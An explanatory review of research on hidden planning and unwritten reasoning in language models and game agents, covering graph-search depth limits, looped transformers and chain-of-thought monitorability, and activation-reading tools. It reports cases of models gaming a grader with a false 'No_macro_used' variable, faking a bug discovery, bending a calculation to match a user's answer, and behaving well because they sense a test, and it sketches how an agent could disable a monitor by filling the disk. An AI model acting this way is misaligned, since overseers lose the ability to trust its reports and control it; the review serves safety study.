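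Suppose the nodes on a path have the numbers 0 to 8, and each starts out with only the next node in its set. Node 0 can reach node 1, and node 1 can reach node 2, so merging their sets takes node 0 as far as node 2. By then, node 2 can reach node 4, so the next merge takes node 0 as far as node 4, and the one after that takes it to node 8. In general:

reach after r merging layers = 2^r

Because each merging layer doubles the reach, fifteen steps need only four such layers, which have a reach of 16. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work that also implies that the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to search graphs with this doubling reach.

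This is compatible with the limit on sequential steps. Each layer still performs one step, but that step can join two long stretches of path that other positions have built in parallel. A large language model has far more layers than this method needs for a path of 20 steps, but training may not lead it to use them this way. Saparov and colleagues found that their models struggled on larger graphs at every model size, even when they could write down intermediate steps.

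### Star graphs and the Clever Hans cheat

A star graph has a central node and several branches of equal length. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the center, and the end of one branch as the goal. For example, the center might be 7 and the goal 4, with these two branches:

7–12–3–4

7–9–1–15

To start toward the goal, the model must choose 12 over 9. The connections near the center don't distinguish them, because 12 and 9 each connect to the center and one other node. The branches are equally long, and the numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph. A model that doesn't trace the whole branch can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right with two branches and 10% with ten. Tracing back from 4 to 3 to 12 gives the answer.

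Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found that transformers failed at this task after ordinary training. The models had to write the whole path, and they were trained with teacher forcing, so the correct earlier nodes were always in the input. Once 12 is in the input, the model only has to look up that 12 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues.

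The cheat makes every node except the first easy to predict, so those nodes no longer provide any training signal for tracing the branch. The model memorizes the first node of each training graph. On a new graph, it picks a random neighbor of the center and follows that branch to its end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) observed that, during training, accuracy on the other nodes rose to 100% while accuracy on the first node stayed at chance for new graphs.

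Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict the path without seeing its earlier nodes, which makes the cheat impossible. These models could solve the task, so at least part of the failure comes from the training method rather than the network's design. However, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that the first node is hard to learn even when it is the only one the model has to predict, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation.

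### Why easy examples matter

By contrast, Saparov and colleagues had trained small transformers that could look ahead 15 steps or more in one pass with nearly perfect accuracy, according to Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) in *The Depth Ceiling*. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, since Saparov and colleagues had mixed shallow problems with deep ones.

A made-up case shows why this would help. Suppose the training graphs have two branches each, with equal numbers of graphs at depths of one to five nodes. A model that can trace branches of up to three nodes solves those and guesses on the rest:

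accuracy = 3/5 × 100% + 2/5 × 50% = 80%

When training graphs vary in depth, a model that can trace three nodes raises its accuracy to 90% by learning to trace a fourth, so training reinforces the change. If every training graph has a depth of five, learning the fourth node brings no benefit, because accuracy stays at 50% until the model can trace the entire branch. Each additional step repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned three steps already has most of what it needs for a fourth.

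The trees used by Brinkmann and colleagues probably helped their model in the same way. A random tree has goals at various depths, and the last few nodes of every path are close to the goal.

### The depth ceiling

Xu and colleagues tested how deep a strategy models can discover without training on easier examples. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. The shallowest graphs had a depth of three, because at a depth of two the answer is the node next to the goal.

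They used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and adjusted accuracy for guessing. For k branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers counted a model as capable of a given depth if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one number of branches. All the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning.

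| Model | Examples it learned from | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 graphs, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 graphs, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 graphs, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 graphs, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 graphs, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

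The small transformer failed at a depth of four even though it had enough layers. Eight would be enough even if each handled only one level, and versions with 16 or 32 layers did no better. Larger models handle many branches much better. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at a depth of three, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly. But going from the small transformer, with 1.6 million parameters, to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth.

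The small transformer first learned to name any neighbor of the center, which raised its accuracy to chance. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorized the training graphs. The larger models followed a similar course. We would expect an abrupt jump if a partly learned strategy brings no benefit.

### What a model can execute and what training discovers

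Xu and colleagues found that language models could carry out longer plans than they could discover through training. Models trained directly on problems with a planning depth of six, seven or eight never did better than chance, but models trained only on a depth of five did better than chance at depths of up to eight.

Teaching the strategy explicitly made a much larger difference. Models trained to write out the path from the goal back to the center solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The researchers also trained the small transformer on written steps and then gradually removed them. On graphs with two branches, it could then trace six nodes internally, twice as many as when it was trained without written steps.

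The mistakes at greater depths hint at how the strategy works. In 95% of its wrong answers, Qwen 2.5-7B chose a node on the correct branch but too far from the center. It seems to have traced back from the goal and stopped too early, since guessing among the center's neighbors would not produce such errors. Attention in the small transformer suggests the same strategy. With three or more branches, the transformer attended mainly to the goal's branch in graphs it had learned to solve, and about equally to all branches in graphs it had not.

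These results do not establish a fixed limit of five or seven steps. GPT-4o learned from only 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit, but doubt it because performance collapses so suddenly. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its result is a lower bound.

It is also unclear how closely the training resembles training in practice. Many real tasks offer partial cues that make a strategy easier to discover. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, which could help a model learn to make longer plans, as it did for Saparov and colleagues. The ceiling is best read as a limit on what models discover when they train on problems of a single depth and are rewarded only for complete success.

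### Frontier models without written reasoning

A later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 benchmarks, with instructions to give the final answer immediately. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens, and on 31 of the benchmarks its answer was a single token.

The results are expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only math problems. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon is only about a minute and a half.

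The headline estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra nearly solved, they got 9 minutes.

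Human time is also a poor measure of planning steps. A person may need several minutes for something that a model has memorized or can calculate in parallel. Horizons were much shorter for puzzles, where the answer depends more on working through consequences:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Time horizon (median estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
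| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 15% | 15 seconds |

We therefore can't conclude that Astra can make a half-hour plan in its activations. The clearest evidence about the number of steps comes from a task in which each lookup gives the starting point for the next. Astra answered all 1,000 of these questions correctly, with chains of up to ten lookups. That is more than the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed on star graphs, but a lookup question specifies the chain to follow, whereas on a star graph the model has to work out that it should start from the goal.

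Astra also did better on some benchmarks when the prompt ended with filler unrelated to the problem, in this case numbers counting upward. With 500 filler tokens, its accuracy in competition math rose by about 12 percentage points. The filler gives the model more positions to work in, and Astra may use them much as the path-finding transformer uses its register tokens. The extra positions allow more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps. On one benchmark, however, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

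### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth does lengthen that chain. In a model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, the activations go through a block of layers several times before the model writes a token. The number of layers they pass through is:

effective depth = layers before the loop + R × layers in the loop + layers after the loop

R is the number of times the looped block runs. A model with 10 layers before the loop, 20 in it and 10 after it has an effective depth of 40 if the block runs once and 100 if it runs four times. The number of weights is the same in both cases.

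The block's output feeds back into its input without first becoming a written token, much as in the Sokoban agents. The loop passes on the entire activation vector, which holds far more information than a single word and cannot be read directly by people.

If the looped block can look up a node's parent, each repetition could take the model one level closer to the root. Looping might also make the strategy easier to discover, because the model could learn the lookup once and reuse it, rather than learning it separately in each layer as an ordinary transformer must. Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible remedy for the difficulties they found. Xu and colleagues did not test a looped transformer, so it is unknown whether looping would raise the depth ceiling they found.

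A looped model still has a limit on sequential steps, because the block runs a limited number of times for each token, but a developer can raise that number without making the model larger. With enough repetitions, the model might carry out a fairly long chain of reasoning without writing it down. That possibility weakens a premise of the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues that long chains of sequential reasoning have to pass through the written text.

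### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*). Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique applied to only part of the architecture and was used to make the model more efficient. Public knowledge of the design still seems to rest on such reports. The AI researcher Raschka treated it as a rumor in an article about looped transformers, and in December draganover (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The number of repetitions is not public.

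OpenAI has been more open about the effect on monitoring. Astra's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can reveal misbehavior, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also concludes in the card that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mainly on tests that instructed the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

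Safety researchers worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Shlegeris did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, feared that later models might do almost all their reasoning in their activations. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

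OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, answered that monitorability had dropped because the model was more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes".

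The benchmark results do not show which of these explanations is correct. A looped model would be expected to perform well on chains of lookups, as Astra does, but a model with more layers or better training could too. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, which fits Korbak's explanation. It also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so architecture can matter even if it was not the main cause in Astra's case. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In the Astra system card, the company commits to a limit on how far monitoring may degrade, but Gizmodo noted that the card does not explain how OpenAI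 would define that limit.

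## Unwritten reasoning about answers, tests and rewards

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Unwritten computation matters more when it concerns misleading a user or passing a safety test than when it concerns a rhyme, so researchers have looked for it in cases involving deception or testing. They have found signs of awareness, reasoning and planning, which are different things. A model is aware of a test if its activations represent the situation as a test. It reasons if it uses one piece of information to work out another. It plans only if it represents a future result and chooses earlier steps because they lead to that result.

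### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The model cannot directly calculate this cosine. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku then wrote a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is about 3.8.

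The attribution graph suggests where 0.8 came from. Features for the suggested "4" combined with features for the multiplication that Haiku was about to perform:

5 × x = 4, so x = 4/5 = 0.8

Haiku worked backward from the user's suggested answer to the cosine, although its written steps go from the cosine to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, its calculation consistently ended at the new answer.

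Haiku behaved differently on a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. It always calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct answer, whatever the user suggested. In another version of the cosine problem, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph for that response showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

In the case with the suggested answer, the model plans backward. It represents a later output, 4, and chooses an earlier one, 0.8, so that 4 will follow. The plan covers only one step of arithmetic, and the user supplied the goal. This is still a problem for anyone who monitors written reasoning, because the text looks like an honest attempt to check the user's answer.

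Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about what they would find. They could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. The model might have something like a goal of agreeing with the user, or a narrower learned habit of making calculations match a stated answer.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

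Safety tests often put a model in a staged situation, and a model that recognizes the staging may behave well for that reason alone. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it tries to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without writing anything about a test, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

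Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one, and used another model to judge whether any description referred to a test. They flagged the whole transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
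|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test, as Anthropic notes in its summary. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. Of the 16 evaluations in the study, ten had more than 5% of their transcripts flagged. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote down its suspicion.

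Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked the measure in three indirect ways. The first was the comparison with real use in the table. Second, they built a steering direction from prompts that told the model it was being tested. Steering toward it raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

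These checks make it likely that the measure responds to how much a situation seems like a test to the model. They do not show how often the model suspects one. The rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens can turn rare errors into a high rate. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a test at 0.5% of tokens, independently of each other, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be:

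1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer than this in ordinary text, but they could be more common in text that resembles a benchmark. The rate also depends on what counts as suspicion. One flagged description of a coding problem said only that the problem was consistent with the SWE-bench format. A model could recognize that format without considering why it had received the problem.

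The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number that openly mentioned a test. This is partly because the 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out.

There is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 is sometimes aware that it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. These measurements do not show whether the awareness changed the model's behavior, and they are not evidence that the model planned to deceive the testers.

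### Reasoning about reward

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

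If the autoencoder's descriptions are right, this was a short plan, because the model wrote a line of code for its effect on a later grade. The output confirms that the variable is false, but the evidence for the motive comes only from the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report changing the model's activations to see whether the false variable would disappear.

Instead, they tested Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

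The researchers then edited the autoencoder's descriptions at one token of the prompt, so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers much more common, while steering in a random direction had less effect. Steering probably worked by changing the model's information about the reward, since the edit did not replace one number with another.

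This is good evidence of unwritten reasoning from a reward rule to an answer, but not of planning over several steps, since the answer is a single number. The behavior was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

A third case looked like deception but probably involved no plan. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result. An attribution graph suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and then gave its own result more weight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed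 the mismatch but had not planned to deceive the user.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way to read a model's activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation at token t would change the vector in the final layer at t and at every later token t′. They then averaged over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

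J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h_ℓ, they apply this average effect and convert the result into word probabilities:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for words, and norm is a rescaling step. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens, the kind of method that revealed Leela's provisional moves. A model may represent the same word differently in different layers, and the Jacobian lens corrects for this.

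Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can express. J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations, but they found that it strongly influences the model's reasoning.

They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

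### Reasoning steps and another planned rhyme

The paper's main experiments exchange one word for another inside the model:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for the two words, c gives the amount of each in the activation, and σ(c) is c with the two amounts swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, such replacements produced the answer that fits the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

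Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has computed the answer, and that the effect of the exchange wasn't due only to the direction for "ant" containing some of the answer "6".

In some problems, the model took two unwritten steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. Activation patching confirmed the order. These experiments show reasoning but not planning, because each step follows from the previous one rather than from a future result.

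One example does involve planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The planned rhyme thus influenced the word before it, which is backward planning. This is only one couplet, however, and the clearest change is just one word before the rhyme. The researchers also swapped the words at every token, so the experiment does not show where the model stores the plan.

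A broader test removed the ten most active word directions at each token. Under the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on questions with an unwritten step fell to near zero. Tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text were almost unaffected. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the idea that a model can store intermediate results in written text instead of internally.

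### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "survival" and "threatening". These words also describe the situation in the emails the model had read, so they do not prove that it had a plan. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

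The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word pieces of this kind, with the following results:

| | Unmodified model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Awareness of being tested therefore seems to be one reason Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in the test, but not the only one. The modified model still declined in 93% of runs, usually for ethical reasons. Besides hiding the signs of a test, the removal may have made the model worse at thinking about hypothetical or false claims in general, because the list included the pieces "hypoth" and "fals".

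A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 looks more like planning. The model had failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" could represent what the model was about to do, or only that the action was dishonest. The researchers reported no intervention that would distinguish the two.

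### Commentary and corrections

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that Anthropic's report changed while they corresponded with Jack Lindsey about it, partly because of their questions. Their involvement probably improved the experiments, but it also means that they were not independent reviewers of a finished study.

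The paper acknowledges that the comparison with the brain is incomplete. In the theory, the workspace sends information back to specialized processors through recurrent connections. A transformer has no such connections within a single forward pass, and the researchers did not show that the model has clearly separate processors.

The lens also has limits that affect any search for plans. It can show only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. It lists words without showing how they are related. A list with "fake" and "grader", for example, would not show whether the model meant to deceive the grader or suspected that the grader was not real. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

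Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate effect for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original.

### How far these tools work as monitors

Researchers can test a monitoring tool properly when they know what a model is hiding. They have therefore trained models to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score outputs during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this.

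Researchers found traces of this objective with three methods. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short test dialogues. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem itself, one of its odd behaviors, from about 48% to 12%. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts, but showed neither word in a comparison model. An AI agent investigating such a model identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with autoencoders and in less than 3% without them.

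The first two results are stronger partly because the researchers knew which concepts to look for. The investigating agent did not, and it failed at least 85% of the time. All three results show that the model represents an objective and, for the poems, that the representation affects its behavior, but none of them shows a plan.

A monitor could also miss behavior that has become automatic. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then identified the passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that a well-practiced harmful behavior might likewise bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads.

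Autoencoders can describe more complex ideas than the Jacobian lens, but their descriptions often contain false claims, and they take a lot of compute to run. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual conversion to words, so it is better suited to checking large amounts of text.

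The need for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to fully explain networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

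## Does internal lookahead amount to run-time optimization?

Several networks use information about future moves or words to choose their current output. Calling them optimizers requires more evidence, and how much more depends on the definition of "optimizer".

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. An objective function is a rule that scores each possibility. A trained network that fits this definition is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective function is called the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the base objective, a separate rule that the training process uses. The mesa-objective is whatever rule led the network to good outputs in training.

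Lookahead along one line of play can fall short of this definition in two ways. A network that plays a knight move because a rook can later reach h4 may have considered no other move, in which case it has not searched. It also doesn't need a stored measure of success, because it may have learned that the knight move is good whenever the rook can follow, and it could apply this rule without scoring the resulting position.

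In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimization" for two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as neural network training, tries out options, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best it has found. A control process acts in the world and gets only one attempt. A thermostat, for instance, turns on the heating when a room is too cold, without trying several temperatures and comparing the results. A more sophisticated controller, such as a guided missile, might predict where its target will be and calculate a course from a formula, but it doesn't have to compare different courses.

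A network that looks ahead along one line is more like the missile than like a selection process. Lookahead also doesn't guarantee that the network is a powerful controller, because that depends on results, and Leela sometimes represents the winning line but plays a different move. A conventional chess program involves both kinds of process, since it gets only one attempt at each game but chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities.

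The definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. Demski points out that this excludes some powerful systems, since a controller could push strongly toward a harmful result without any internal search, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. A network may therefore be unsafe even if it does no search.

### Four properties to test

Demski describes the distinction as a rough one, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. It is easier to test for four specific properties:

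- The network represents future outcomes, such as a later move or word.
- These representations influence its present choice.
- It represents several alternatives and chooses among them by some criterion.
- The same process works in new situations and for new goals.

Probing, patching and steering can show whether a network represents future outcomes and uses them. To test whether the network compares options, researchers can make the expected result of one option worse and see whether it switches to another. To test for flexibility, they can change the situation or the goal and see whether the network forms a suitable new plan.

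A network that looks ahead and also compares alternatives by an explicit objective is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The definition does not require the network to plan well in unfamiliar situations, but that ability matters for safety, because a network that plans well only in familiar situations is not much more dangerous than one that has memorized good responses to them.

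| | Represents future outcomes | Uses them to choose | Compares alternatives | Works in new situations and for new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Strong evidence in selected puzzles | Strong evidence in selected puzzles | Partial | Partial for situations, untested for goals |
| Sokoban agent | Strong | Strong | Partial, with a crude criterion | Strong for new layouts, untested for new kinds of goal |
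| Graph transformers | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong for new graphs and goal nodes, but only in one kind of puzzle |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (rhymes) | Strong in one couplet, present in about half of the poems studied | Strong in one couplet | Weak | Partial |
| Open language models (rhymes) | Often a rhyme sound, rarely a specific word | Partial, and varies by model | No good evidence | Partial |

The evidence that these networks compare candidate plans is much weaker than the evidence that they look ahead. The Sokoban agent comes closest, but it checks little more than whether a route connects without hitting an obstacle. No experiment has shown that Leela evaluates the position at the end of each line of play, or that Claude estimates how good a line of verse each candidate rhyme would produce.

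The small transformer that works up a tree from the goal never has to choose between continuations. Graph transformers that store which nodes are reachable could use that information to check whether a possible next step leads to the goal, but this yes-or-no check would not rank plans.

The systems also differ in how flexibly they plan. The Sokoban agent can plan on new layouts, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets. The graph transformers receive the goal as part of the input, so they can plan toward any node. Claude can often aim for a rhyme word that researchers inject, though it does not always prepare for that word.

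Whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimizer depends mainly on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The researchers who reverse-engineered the Sokoban agent call it a mesa-optimizer. A stricter reader could object that nobody has found a stored score for each plan, and that the agent's criterion exists only in how its arrows strengthen and weaken each other.

### How hidden planning could defeat a safeguard

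Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write software and penalizes it whenever it turns off a monitoring program. The monitor also stops working when the computer's disk is full, but this never happened in training. The worry about hidden planning is that the agent could work this out for itself and fill the disk. The argument has five steps:

1. Training penalizes only the failures that occur in training, so it can leave gaps like this one.
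2. Training can produce a network that plans at run time.
3. Such a network can form plans for situations that it never met in training, including plans that use a gap in a safeguard.
4. The network has a criterion that favors using the gap.
5. The plan does not appear in the output, which looks like a series of ordinary actions.

The claim that training leaves gaps is well supported. In thousands of chess puzzles, Leela chooses a move that its own training target would have penalized, probably because such positions were too rare in training to correct the habit. If a gap shows up in one of every million situations and training covers 100,000 of them, the chance that training never includes it is:

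(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 90%

A purely reactive agent would also very rarely encounter the gap in use. An agent that plans could cause the situation itself, so the gap's rarity would offer much less protection. In the example, the agent would create large temporary files, which might look like a normal part of the job.

There is also good evidence that training can produce networks that plan, at least in narrow settings. The evidence that they can plan in new situations is weaker. The Sokoban agent can find detours around new walls, but these involve the same kinds of pushes and obstacles it met in training. To exploit a gap in a safeguard, an agent would need to know how the safeguard works and predict what would make it fail. None of the game or rhyme experiments tests anything like this.

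The closest evidence is OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The conclusion also rests mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it does not show what the model would do without that instruction.

Good evidence supports the claim that a model's output can hide short plans. A single chess move doesn't reveal how the network chose it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a user's suggested answer, the calculation it wrote looked like an honest attempt to check that answer. Long plans are harder to hide, because the model may have to write part of the plan down and take many visible actions to carry it out.

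The remaining step, the claim that the network has a criterion that favors using the gap, has the least support. Without it, the other four steps describe only a capable planner.

### Planning and having goals of one's own

None of the game or rhyme results shows an objective that conflicts with training. The Sokoban agent plans to put boxes on targets, which is what its training rewarded. Leela represents strong lines of play, and Claude plans a word that rhymes. In other experiments, the goal came from the input. The graph transformers received a goal node, and Haiku calculated backward from an answer the user supplied.

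A network could still pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on if both led to the same behavior during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. To find out which, researchers would have to put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it then planned efficient routes to the red objects, its planning would have carried over to the new maze, but its objective would not be the one its trainers intended.

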